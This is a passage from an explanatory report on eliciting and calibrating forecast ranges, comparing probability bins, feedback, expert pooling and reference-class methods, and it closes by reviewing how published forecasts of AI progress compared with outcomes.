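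This procedure aims for the shortest range that holds 90% of the probability, which may not be the range from P5 to P95. Here the range leaves out nothing at the bottom and 10% at the top, so its upper end, 12.3 days, is the developer's P90. Her P5 and P95 are about 3.1 and 13.7 days. A planner who takes 12.3 days as the P95 misses part of the upper tail, which matters most for a deadline. Reading the fractiles directly from the bins is safer, and they can all be read from one set of answers.

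#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead in three formats: a single 90% range, a P5 and a P95 given separately, and nine bins. Each person used all three, in random order.

| Format | Hit rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| One 90% range | 73.8% | 23.6°F |
| P5 and P95 | 73.8% | 33.2°F |
| Bins, converted to a 90% range | 88.3% | 31.8°F |

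Only the bins produced calibrated ranges. Ranges from separate fractiles were just as wide on average, but eight people gave very wide answers, which raised the mean width without adding many hits. The bins did not improve people's estimates of the weather, since the centres of the ranges were no closer to the truth in one format than in another.

The actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F, so a month of unusual weather could have changed every hit rate in the table. They also fell near the middle of the scale, whose bins ran from below 40°F to 110°F or above, so someone who knew nothing about the weather could have guessed roughly where the answer was.

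In the second experiment, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington, DC. It had the same weakness, because the actual values were between 31°F and 40°F, almost exactly in the middle of the scales offered. The hit rate was 74% with bins and 29% with single ranges. Only 24 people gave single ranges, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The third experiment removed the hint. In a laboratory, 334 people estimated when sixteen twentieth-century American presidents were first elected, using either ten decade-long bins or a 90% range limited to that century. The true years fell all along the scale. The bin ranges contained the right year 77% of the time, compared with 54% for the single ranges, but were twice as wide, at 36 years compared with 18. The bins therefore help even without a hint, though 77% is still well short of 90%.

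#### How the bins shape the answer

In the Washington experiment, Haran and colleagues varied the scale (100 or 200 degrees) and the number of bins (ten or twenty). With 10-degree bins, doubling the scale made almost no difference to the width of people's ranges (33.4°F and 33.5°F), but narrower bins led to narrower ranges. People given twenty bins put some probability in 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people given ten. On the same scale, people with twenty bins needed twice as many to express the same belief but used only about one and a half times as many, so their answers covered about three-quarters as many degrees.

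Coarse bins reduce overprecision partly by widening people's ranges mechanically. Someone who is sure of the temperature to within five degrees can't express that with 20-degree bins, so a range computed from their answers will be wider than the one they have in mind, whether or not they have any doubts about it.

Unequal bins can distort answers more, particularly when people have little information. Suppose a developer who knows nothing about a task gives equal probability to "under 5 days", "5 to 10", "10 to 20" and "over 20". She has assigned 25% to more than 20 days. If the form splits the last bin into "20 to 40" and "over 40", and she again divides her probability equally, that figure rises to 40%, even though she has learned nothing new about the task. Few people answer this mechanically, but anyone who leans towards equal shares will shift in the same direction.

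Open-ended bins are another problem, because a probability for "14 days or more" doesn't show how far above 14 days the estimate extends. Haran and colleagues treated each end bin as 10 degrees wide. Soll and colleagues warn that their measure of concentration depends on the number of bins and on where the end bins begin, so they kept the number constant within each subject. Measured uncertainty in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also changed when the survey's bins changed.

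### Whether bins reduce overconfidence

Filling in bins gives wider ranges, but the people doing it may not be any less confident. Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people think they are supposed to put something in every bin. If people give a few percent to outcomes they think are impossible, the 90% range computed from their answers will be wider than the range they believe.

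To test this, they ran ten experiments in which online participants predicted the scores of football and basketball games, or how many other participants would prefer, for example, Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some also filled in bins, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. Everyone then answered the same confidence questions, rating their confidence in their best guess and, in most of the experiments, giving the probability that it was within a few points of the truth.

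Hu and Simmons expected filling in bins to lower people's confidence, but it usually raised it slightly. In one experiment on American football scores, predictions were within five points of the result 38% of the time, while people put the chance at 60% on average. People who had filled in bins put it about four percentage points higher than those who had done neither task. The increase was about the same whether people made their best guess before or after filling in the bins. In two experiments on basketball, it was about five percentage points. One experiment on preferences found no effect. Bins did not significantly reduce confidence in any of the ten experiments.

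The last three experiments helped explain why. People who only ticked the bins that might contain the answer were no more confident than those who did nothing, and slightly less confident in one experiment. Assigning probabilities to the bins raised confidence again. Most people gave more than half of their probability to the three bins nearest their guess, and seeing this may have persuaded them that their guess was right.

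Hu and Simmons also found direct evidence for their suspicion. Some of the basketball participants ticked the bins they thought possible and then, on the next page, spread 100% over all the bins. More than 60% of these participants gave some probability to a bin they had just left unticked. They may have filled those bins out of politeness, but they may also have had second thoughts on seeing the bins again, which the method is supposed to prompt.

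#### Two kinds of confidence

In most of their experiments, Hu and Simmons replicated Haran and colleagues' main result that ranges computed from bins are wider than ranges people give directly. The two groups disagree more about what overconfidence is than about the data, since Haran and colleagues measured it by the width of a range and Hu and Simmons by people's confidence in a single guess.

Filling in bins can make people more confident in their best guess while also leading them to give extreme outcomes more probability. Suppose a football fan guesses that a team will score 24 points, thinks there is a 60% chance of being within five, and gives a 90% range of 14 to 34. After filling in bins, she puts 65% within five points of 24, but also a few percent on "6 points or fewer" and "43 points or more". Her 90% range might now be 10 to 40.

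Hu and Simmons argue that trust in the guess is the better measure. In one of their experiments, people could bet a bonus on their guess being within five points. Their willingness to bet correlated at 0.28 with the confidence they stated, but only at −0.05 with the width of their ranges and −0.11 with the width computed from bins. But the bet was about the guess itself, so it clearly favored a question about the guess over one about the ends of a 90% range.

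For a planner who needs a P10 and a P90, the relevant test of a range is its hit rate, and bins had a higher hit rate than single ranges in all three of Haran and colleagues' experiments. A range that widened because of the form is still more useful than one that misses half the time. The criticism still matters, because if the extra width comes from the form and not from the person's doubts, it will be about the same for easy and hard questions and will change when someone redraws the bins. It also means that bins are a poor choice when the planner wants the probability of landing close to the estimate, such as the chance that a task finishes within a day of its plan. Soll and colleagues' participants were still overconfident when they filled in bins.

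#### Whether practice carries over

If using bins changes how people think, it should improve their later answers in other formats. In the experiment on presidents, people who used bins first later gave 90% ranges averaging 20.8 years, compared with 15.6 years for people who started with ranges. Haran found a similar effect in his doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, even when the two questions were unrelated.

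In Haran's further experiments, filling in bins improved people's later ranges only under narrow conditions. It helped when people had seen a fairly uniform set of values and then filled in bins across a wide scale, but had no effect when the values they had seen were already varied. When he changed how long people saw the values, only a moderate time helped. Haran suggests that bins make people doubt themselves when the scale clashes with what they remember. Hu and Simmons did not find the carry-over in what they consider a cleaner test. Using bins every time is therefore a better way to get calibrated answers than relying on them as training.

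### The formats compared

The table gives the figures for each format. The hit rates are comparable only within a study, because the questions differ so much in difficulty. For example, the single 90% range contained the truth 74% of the time for temperatures in Pittsburgh and 29% in Washington. A dash means no figure is available.

| Format and study | Stated level | Hit rate | Width | Known weakness |
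|---|---|---|---|---|
| One range, Pittsburgh temperatures (Haran and colleagues) | 90% | 73.8% | 23.6°F | Width hardly changes with the level asked for |
| P5 and P95 asked separately, same study | 90% | 73.8% | 33.2°F | A few very wide answers inflate the average |
| Bins, same study | 90% | 88.3% | 31.8°F | Scale may hint at the answer |
| One range, presidents (Haran and colleagues) | 90% | 54.3% | 18.2 years | As above |
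| Bins, presidents, same study | 90% | 76.9% | 36.3 years | Width depends on bin size, and trust in the best guess may rise |
| One range, software tasks (Jørgensen) | 90% | 66% | 1.12 times the midpoint | Developers may fear that wide ranges look incompetent |
| Judged range, converted, same study | 90% | 88% | 1.38 times the midpoint | Needs an assumed curve, and does not single out risky tasks |
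| Judged limits, company projects (Jørgensen) | 88% on average | 87% | Set in advance, from half to twice the estimate | Tested only at high confidence, on 23 projects |
| Four steps, expert predictions (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues) | 80% after rescaling | 68.1% | – | Relies on the expert's own confidence and on the rescaling rule |

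## Correcting ranges with feedback, pooled judgments and past errors

Asking a better question draws out more of what one person knows but adds no new information, whereas feedback, pooling and past errors do. Feedback compares a person's earlier ranges with the outcomes, which must arrive quickly and often. Pooling combines ranges from several people, and it needs judges who don't all make the same mistake. A range can also be calculated from past errors, given a history of similar finished cases. Someone has to do the arithmetic, because estimators tend to ignore their past errors when they set ranges by judgment.

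### Weather forecasters

*The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) describes the best-known case of well-calibrated ranges. Nine forecasters at the US National Weather Service's offices in Denver and Milwaukee predicted high and low temperatures 12 to 36 hours ahead during their normal shifts. Five set the ends of their 50% and 75% ranges themselves. Each gave a median, split the range below it into two equally likely parts to find the P25, split the part below the P25 the same way to find the P12.5, and then did the same above the median.

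| | Denver (132 forecasts) | Milwaukee (432 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of 50% ranges | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| Hit rate of 75% ranges | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| Average width of 50% ranges | 6.2°F | 5.9°F |
| Width of 50% ranges based on the previous five years' weather | 14.8°F | 14.5°F |

The forecasters' ranges were close to calibrated and less than half as wide as ranges based on past weather. Starting from the median did not narrow their ranges.

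These forecasters had unusual advantages. The Weather Service had published probabilities of rain since 1965, so the forecasters averaged more than five years' practice with probabilities. They learned every outcome within a day and a half, and one day's forecast is much like the next. Computer forecasts gave them a starting figure for the temperature. They could not influence the weather or please a client by predicting a low number.

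It is unclear whether feedback made them calibrated. Murphy and Winkler compared the first and second halves of each person's forecasts and found no sign of learning. The forecaster who did best had the least experience, a year and a half. The other four forecasters had the same job and saw the same daily outcomes, but they judged the probability of ranges 5 and 9 degrees wide around their medians. In Denver, they gave the 9-degree ranges an average probability of 80%, and 66% of these ranges contained the temperature. In Milwaukee, the figures were 72% and 66%. With so few people, individual differences could explain the difference between the groups, but daily feedback did not make everyone calibrated. Nobody asked for ranges with a probability above 75%, so the experiments don't show how well these forecasters would have judged a P5 and a P95.

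### Software developers with feedback

Experimenters can give software developers feedback nearly as quickly. Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* cites the thirty-task experiment in which the hit rate of developers' 90% ranges rose from 64% to 70% and then 81%. Even after twenty outcomes, the ranges missed 19% of the time, almost twice the intended 10%. A manager who finishes two projects a year would need ten years to see twenty outcomes.

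Having estimators count their hits did not make their ranges well calibrated either. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg had 13 professionals estimate ten tasks, with feedback after each. After the seventh task, the professionals counted how many of their 90% ranges had contained the outcome, and the researchers reminded them that nine in ten should. The hit rate for the last five tasks, three of which came after the count, was 68%.

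#### Who improves

In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen studied five students who each wrote 14 to 18 small programs and ten professional consultants who each made the same five changes to a web system. Before each task, they estimated the hours it would take, then gave the probability that the actual time would be within 90% to 110%, 60% to 150%, and 50% to 200% of the estimate. Three of the five students improved with feedback, but perhaps only one of the ten professionals did.

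Both groups were most overconfident about the narrowest range. Over their first five tasks, the students gave it an average probability of 50%, but it contained 16% of the outcomes. Over their last five, they gave it 43%, but it contained 8%. For the widest range, their probabilities were within eight percentage points of the hit rate throughout. This supports Jørgensen's warning that people may judge a given range well only when it is wide.

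The hit rate of the professionals' widest range rose from 60% on the first three tasks to 80% on the last two, but their confidence hardly changed. As they became familiar with the system, their average estimation error fell from 74% to 28%, so the same ranges contained more outcomes. On an unfamiliar system, they would probably have been as overconfident as before.

Six developers either improved or gave realistic probabilities by the end, and five of them used an explicit method. Some compared their confidence with their past hit rate, and others recalled how far off they had been on one or two similar tasks. Of the other nine developers, seven relied mainly on intuition. The researchers had to interpret comments and interviews to classify the methods, though one of them did so without knowing how well each person had done.

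Some developers also discounted the feedback. They counted a task that finished five minutes outside the range as a hit, and often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions. A written rule that bases the next probability on the recent hit rate prevents this. If three of a developer's last ten "90% to 110%" ranges contained the outcome, her probability for the next one should be about 30%. An informal check by Gruschke and Jørgensen suggested that this rule would have beaten the students' own judgments, but not those of the professionals, who had only a few related tasks to learn from.

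### Averaging two people's ranges

Suppose one developer gives an 80% range of 4 to 8 days for a task and another gives 12 to 16 days. A planner can combine these into one range by averaging the ends, which gives 8 to 12 days. The planner can also average the distributions, which means averaging the probabilities the two developers give to each possible length. If both distributions are bell curves, the results are as follows.

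| | P10 | P50 | P90 | Width of the 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Second developer | 12 | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Average of the ends | 8 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Average of the distributions | 4.7 | 10 | 15.3 | 10.6 |

Averaging the ends ignores the disagreement. The result is as narrow as each developer's own range, and it covers lengths that each developer gave only a 10% chance. Averaging the distributions keeps the disagreement, because the variance of a pooled distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of their centres. Each developer's standard deviation is about 1.6 days, and the centres, 6 and 14 days, are each 4 days from their average of 10. The pooled standard deviation is therefore √(1.6² + 4²), or about 4.3 days. If the developers had agreed on the centre, both methods would have given the same range.

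The pooled distribution has two peaks, at 6 and 14 days, and its median is 10 days, a length that neither developer thinks likely. Someone who reads only the median can't see the two peaks. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the same effect with two other bell curves. Averaging the probabilities produces two peaks, whereas averaging the fractiles always produces one.

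#### Which average to use

The better method depends on whether the individual ranges are already wide enough. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that averaging the distributions of calibrated experts gives a result that is too wide, but notes that a plain average can suit overconfident experts. Suppose two calibrated forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 days. The midpoint of their forecasts has errors with a standard deviation of about 1.4 days, because their mistakes partly cancel. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives a standard deviation of 2 days, which is too wide, and averaging their distributions gives about 2.4.

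If the two developers' ranges were calibrated and their errors independent, their centres would typically differ by about 2 days. Their 8-day difference would then be extremely unlikely, so at least one of them is probably overconfident, and the wider pooled distribution is safer.

Statisticians still disagree about whether to average fractiles or distributions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which averaging fractiles did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) cites advice against averaging fractiles and proposes a compromise whose variance, under certain assumptions, falls between those of the two methods. Most people's ranges are too narrow, which favours averaging distributions unless records show that the judges are calibrated.

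#### Judges who share a mistake

Pooling helps little if everyone errs in the same direction. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, tried several ways of combining the ranges of the twenty Norwegian software professionals who had estimated a 2,400-hour project in teams of four. When they averaged the minimums and maximums within each team, none of the five resulting ranges contained the actual effort. When they took each team's lowest minimum and highest maximum, two of the five did. The ranges that the teams agreed on in discussion also contained the actual effort for two teams, and were only about a third as wide, relative to the estimate, as the lowest-to-highest ranges.

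By a rough calculation from the individual ranges, averaging the distributions would also have succeeded for two of the five teams. In each of those two, one engagement manager's range contained the actual figure, and averaging kept enough of that manager's distribution to reach it. In the other three teams, nobody's range went high enough, so the average could not reach the figure either. All five results come from one project, so they are weak evidence about which method is best in general, but they show why a planner should choose judges with different backgrounds.

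### Pooling a panel of experts

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) tested pooling on answers from an earlier panel of eleven experts on erosion in embankment dams. The panel had answered eleven test questions with a P5, a P50 and a P95. The individual experts' 90% ranges missed the true value on most of the questions.

The researchers combined the answers both with a plain average of the eleven distributions and with a statistical model that treated each expert's three numbers as data. The model allowed for experts with similar jobs tending to give similar answers, so that seven consultants would not count as seven independent opinions. The researchers then scored everyone by the logarithm of the probability density at the true value, which rewards distributions that are both narrow and correct.

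| | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Worst individual expert | −8.14 |
| Best individual expert | −2.78 |
| Plain average of the distributions | −1.70 |
| Statistical model | −0.68 |

Even the plain average did better than the best expert, and a planner would not have known in advance who that was. The gap of 1.08 between their scores means the average gave the true values about three times as much density as the best expert did. The model's ranges were much wider than the individual experts' ranges and included the true value for all eleven questions. Eleven questions is a small sample, but the model also scored higher than the plain average in most of the 45 panels in a database that Cooke helped compile.

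#### Weighting by performance

Cooke, whose panels supply much of the record on experts' hit rates, argues that experts should not all count equally. In his method, an expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration score on the test questions and a measure of how concentrated their distributions are. The analyst averages the distributions with these weights, keeping whichever group of experts gives the combined distribution the highest score.

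The calibration score falls so steeply that two experts with the same hit rate can get very different weights. In the earlier example, the expert with misses on both sides scored 0.10 and the expert with misses on one side scored 0.006. If their distributions are equally concentrated, the first gets 94% of the weight and the second 6%.

Weighting experts may help because many do very badly on the test questions, and a plain average gives them as much influence as anyone else. The comparison by Wilson and colleagues offers some indirect support. Across the 45 panels, they estimated a 99.9% probability that their model was better on average than equal weighting, but only a 66% probability that it was better than Cooke's weighting. This suggests that Cooke's method improved on equal weighting, although they did not compare the two directly. They scored each question with weights based only on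 the other questions, so experts' luck on a question could not inflate the result for that question.

Wilson and colleagues point out that the method often gives nearly all the weight to a few experts, and in many cases to one. The planner then loses the variety of opinion that makes a pooled distribution wide enough. Critics also object that the method treats the experts' judgments as independent, even though the experts have usually read the same evidence and talked to each other. Good test questions are also hard to write, and answering them takes up the experts' time.

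With only ten or so test questions, chance also has a large effect on experts' scores. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will still get nine or ten hits out of ten about 15% of the time, and might then receive most of the weight. Weighting is therefore safest with many test questions that closely resemble the real one. Such questions may not exist for forecasts of distant events, so a plain average is easier to defend there.

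### Building a range from past errors

A developer with a record of finished tasks can base a range on that record instead of on how uncertain she feels. Suppose she takes ten similar tasks and divides the actual length of each by her estimate. The ratios, from smallest to largest, are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6. She estimates that a new task will take 6 days.

- **The middle.** The median ratio is 1.15, halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so her P50 is 6.9 days.
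- **The full span.** Multiplying 6 by the lowest and highest ratios gives 4.8 to 15.6 days. A new case has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the span of ten similar ones, so this is an 82% range.
- **A narrower range.** Leaving out the lowest and highest ratios gives 5.4 to 11.4 days, which is a 64% range.

The median ratio moves the centre of her range up to correct for her habit of underestimating, and the spread of the ratios corrects the width. A 90% range requires at least 19 ratios unless she assumes the ratios follow a particular curve.

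Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested a version of this method on 145 finished software tasks. They set the range for each task from the errors on other tasks that were similar in size and had been estimated in a similar way. The 90% ranges contained 85% of the outcomes, and the 60% ranges contained 58%. When they assumed instead that errors followed a bell curve, the 60% ranges contained 81% of the outcomes, because most errors were small but a few very large ones widened the curve.

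They also compared the method with human judgment, using the 13 professionals who had estimated ten tasks with feedback. The table gives results for the last five tasks. Widths are medians, relative to the estimate.

| Source of the range | Stated level | Hit rate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professional's own judgment | 90% | 68% | 1.3 |
| The professional's past errors | 90% | 82% | 2.8 |
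| The professional's past errors | 73% | 68% | 1.7 |
| A formula based on the size of the task | 90% | 80% | 6.0 |
| The formula's past errors | 90% | 80% | 1.6 |

Ranges based on past errors had a hit rate much closer to 90%, but they were more than twice as wide. Each used only five to nine earlier tasks, so a hit rate of 82% is about as good as could be expected. At the same hit rate of 68%, the professionals set somewhat narrower ranges themselves, which suggests that they knew something useful about the individual tasks. Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest training developers to use their past errors when they set their own ranges. The two rows for the formula are the least certain because they come from a single set of five ranges.

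### Remembering past errors without using them

Reminding people of past errors is a poor substitute for calculating a range from those errors. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence*, Jørgensen and Moløkken asked nineteen teams from a Norwegian company to estimate the work on a web system and give a minimum and a maximum that they were "almost sure" would contain the actual effort. Nine of the teams first wrote down how far similar projects had missed their estimates.

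On average, these nine teams recalled that 34% of similar projects had overrun by more than 50%. Yet they set their maximum at only 146% of the most likely effort, about the same as the other ten teams' 150%. By their own account, about a third of such projects would exceed that maximum. The reminder affected only the minimum, which was 88% of the most likely effort, compared with 71% for the other teams. Raising the minimum was reasonable, since the teams recalled few overestimates, but it made their ranges narrower.

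Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, corrects the estimate for a new project using the overruns of finished ones instead of the planners' own judgment. His method is called reference class forecasting. In 2004, he and the consulting firm COWI prepared such corrections for Britain's Department for Transport. For a railway, planners who accepted a 50% chance of overrunning would add 40% to the estimate, and those who accepted only a 20% chance would add 57%. A line estimated at £1 billion would then have a P50 of £1.4 billion and a P80 of £1.57 billion. Most of this correction raises the central estimate, which widening the planners' ranges would not do.

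Both methods assume that planners will keep making the same errors. If planners have started to allow for overruns, the correction counts those overruns twice. Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest that the planner can then set the average error to zero and keep the spread. This option is easy to abuse, because teams often believe that their current estimate is the accurate one.

### Which past cases count

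The result also depends on which finished cases the planner includes. Suppose the developer notices that her three largest ratios, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6, all came from tasks that relied on a new supplier. If the new task does too, those three give a range of 9 to 15.6 days. If it doesn't, the other seven give 4.8 to 7.8 days. Both ranges are less reliable than the range from all ten, because the span of three past cases contains the next one half the time, and the span of seven does so 75% of the time.

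A broad group of past cases may include many that are unlike the new one, while a narrow group may have too few to show the extremes. Planners may also be tempted to pick the group that gives the answer they prefer, so they should choose the cases before looking at their errors. Jørgensen and Sjøberg add that the right cases are those with a similar degree of uncertainty, which may not be the ones with similar content. For example, a familiar task with changing requirements may belong with other tasks whose requirements changed. In their data, errors varied more on large tasks than on small ones, even when the average size of the error was about the same.

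Some records also understate the uncertainty. When a specification is vague, developers can trim the work to fit the estimate, so the ratio of actual to estimated effort comes out close to 1. That record is a poor guide to a task with fixed requirements.

Unfinished cases are easy to overlook because they have no final figure. Jørgensen and Moløkken retell a story from Kahneman and Tversky about a team writing a school textbook. The members' estimates for the first version ranged from 18 months to three years. When the leader asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar groups had needed, the expert recalled that most had never finished and the rest had taken five to nine years. A range based only on the finished books would leave out the most common outcome, so the planner should state the chance of never finishing separately.

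## How forecast ranges about AI progress have fared

Several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress since 2021, and many can now be checked against what happened. AI has usually advanced faster than the typical forecaster expected. But the published results are mostly group medians and average probabilities, and hardly anyone has reported how often individual ranges contained the outcome. So the record is better evidence that forecasters expected milestones too late than that their ranges were too narrow.

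### One person's range and a group's spread

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of LEAP, a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, 60 superforecasters with excellent records in earlier tournaments on world events, and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, with prizes for accuracy. Panelists give a probability for an event and usually a P25, P50 and P75 for a quantity, so each person's range from P25 to P75 is a 50% range.

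Hundreds of such answers can be summarised as several different ranges. For example, one question asks what share of American work hours will involve help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert's P50 was 18%, and Murphy and colleagues report three ranges around it.

| Range | Low | High | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median P25 to median P75 | 9% | 28% | How unsure a typical expert is |
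| Middle half of the experts' P50s | 9% | 30% | How much experts disagree |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% | 34.6% | Both together |

The ranges in the first two rows are almost the same here, but they could differ. If every expert were certain and they all disagreed, the second range would be wide and the first would have zero width. Only the first resembles an elicited range, and Murphy and colleagues warn against reading even that one as an ordinary confidence interval. Its two ends are medians of separate sets of answers, so they may come from different people.

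The researchers built the pooled distribution by fitting a curve to each person's three numbers and averaging the curves. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance on this question and disagreement for the rest. Across all the questions that asked for fractiles, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% and disagreement for 51%. Nobody gave a value below their P25 or above their P75, so the pooled P5 and P95 depend heavily on the type of curve fitted.

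A forecast of a vote share can also be mistaken for a probability. One LEAP question asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's development. The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

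### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the scores landed in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up for 2023.

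Accounts differ on who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters missed by the widest margin, while Steinhardt and the users of the forecasting website Metaculus were best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The results cover too few benchmarks to show which group to trust.

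The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on the risks in question. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the outcomes concerned AI: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

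| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances of a result at least that good, three of the four outcomes were above the superforecasters' group P90, and one was above the experts'. The tournament asked participants for fractiles from P5 to P95 on questions about quantities, so individual ranges could be checked directly. The institute's summary gives probabilities, medians and accuracy scores, but no hit rates.

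Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The participants were not cautious about technology in general, and always expecting faster progress would have made their climate forecasts worse. Forecasts have erred in both directions even within energy, since earlier panels underestimated how fast wind and solar costs would fall.

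Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the resolved questions. Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the evidence did not show that the median beat the trend rule.

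### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It collected a single figure from each respondent for each quantity, so it has no individual ranges to score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later published the outcomes.

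| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
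| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, the Cybench median was 20 points too low, and the revenue median was about half the true figure. The medians for software and public concern were too high. Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, but this is little evidence of a general bias, because at least five would be above it about 23% of the time if the medians were calibrated and the outcomes independent.

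Some of the accuracy came from information released while the survey was open. OpenAI announced a model, o3, that scored 24% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. That score was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The final median of 40% therefore includes answers from people who knew about the jump.

Other starting figures were out of date, which could shift everyone's forecasts in the same direction. The survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score, although a US government institute had measured 45%. The revenue figure relied on an OpenAI number from August, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so the outdated figure explains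 only a small part of the forecasting error.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for computer security, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened. In May 2025, however, Binksmith and colleagues had expected the weapons question to have no answer, because OpenAI had replaced the rating system the question referred to. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, but forecasts for the end of that year can't be scored yet.

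People who expected very fast progress have overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progress month by month. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they put the figure nearer 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

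### The panel's forecasts and later events

LEAP's first outcomes also point towards faster progress than the median panelist expected. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

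The percentages make the miss look more dramatic than it was. A reader commented on the institute's post that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. Each extra problem adds almost seven points. The question also counts the best score so far, so later scores can't reverse a lucky result on a small set. An outcome above the median forecast can still fall within people's ranges, and the top quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

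METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast this measure for the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In under three weeks, the measure had risen by more than 80% of the increase that the median expert expected in more than eight months.

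#### The Millennium Prize question

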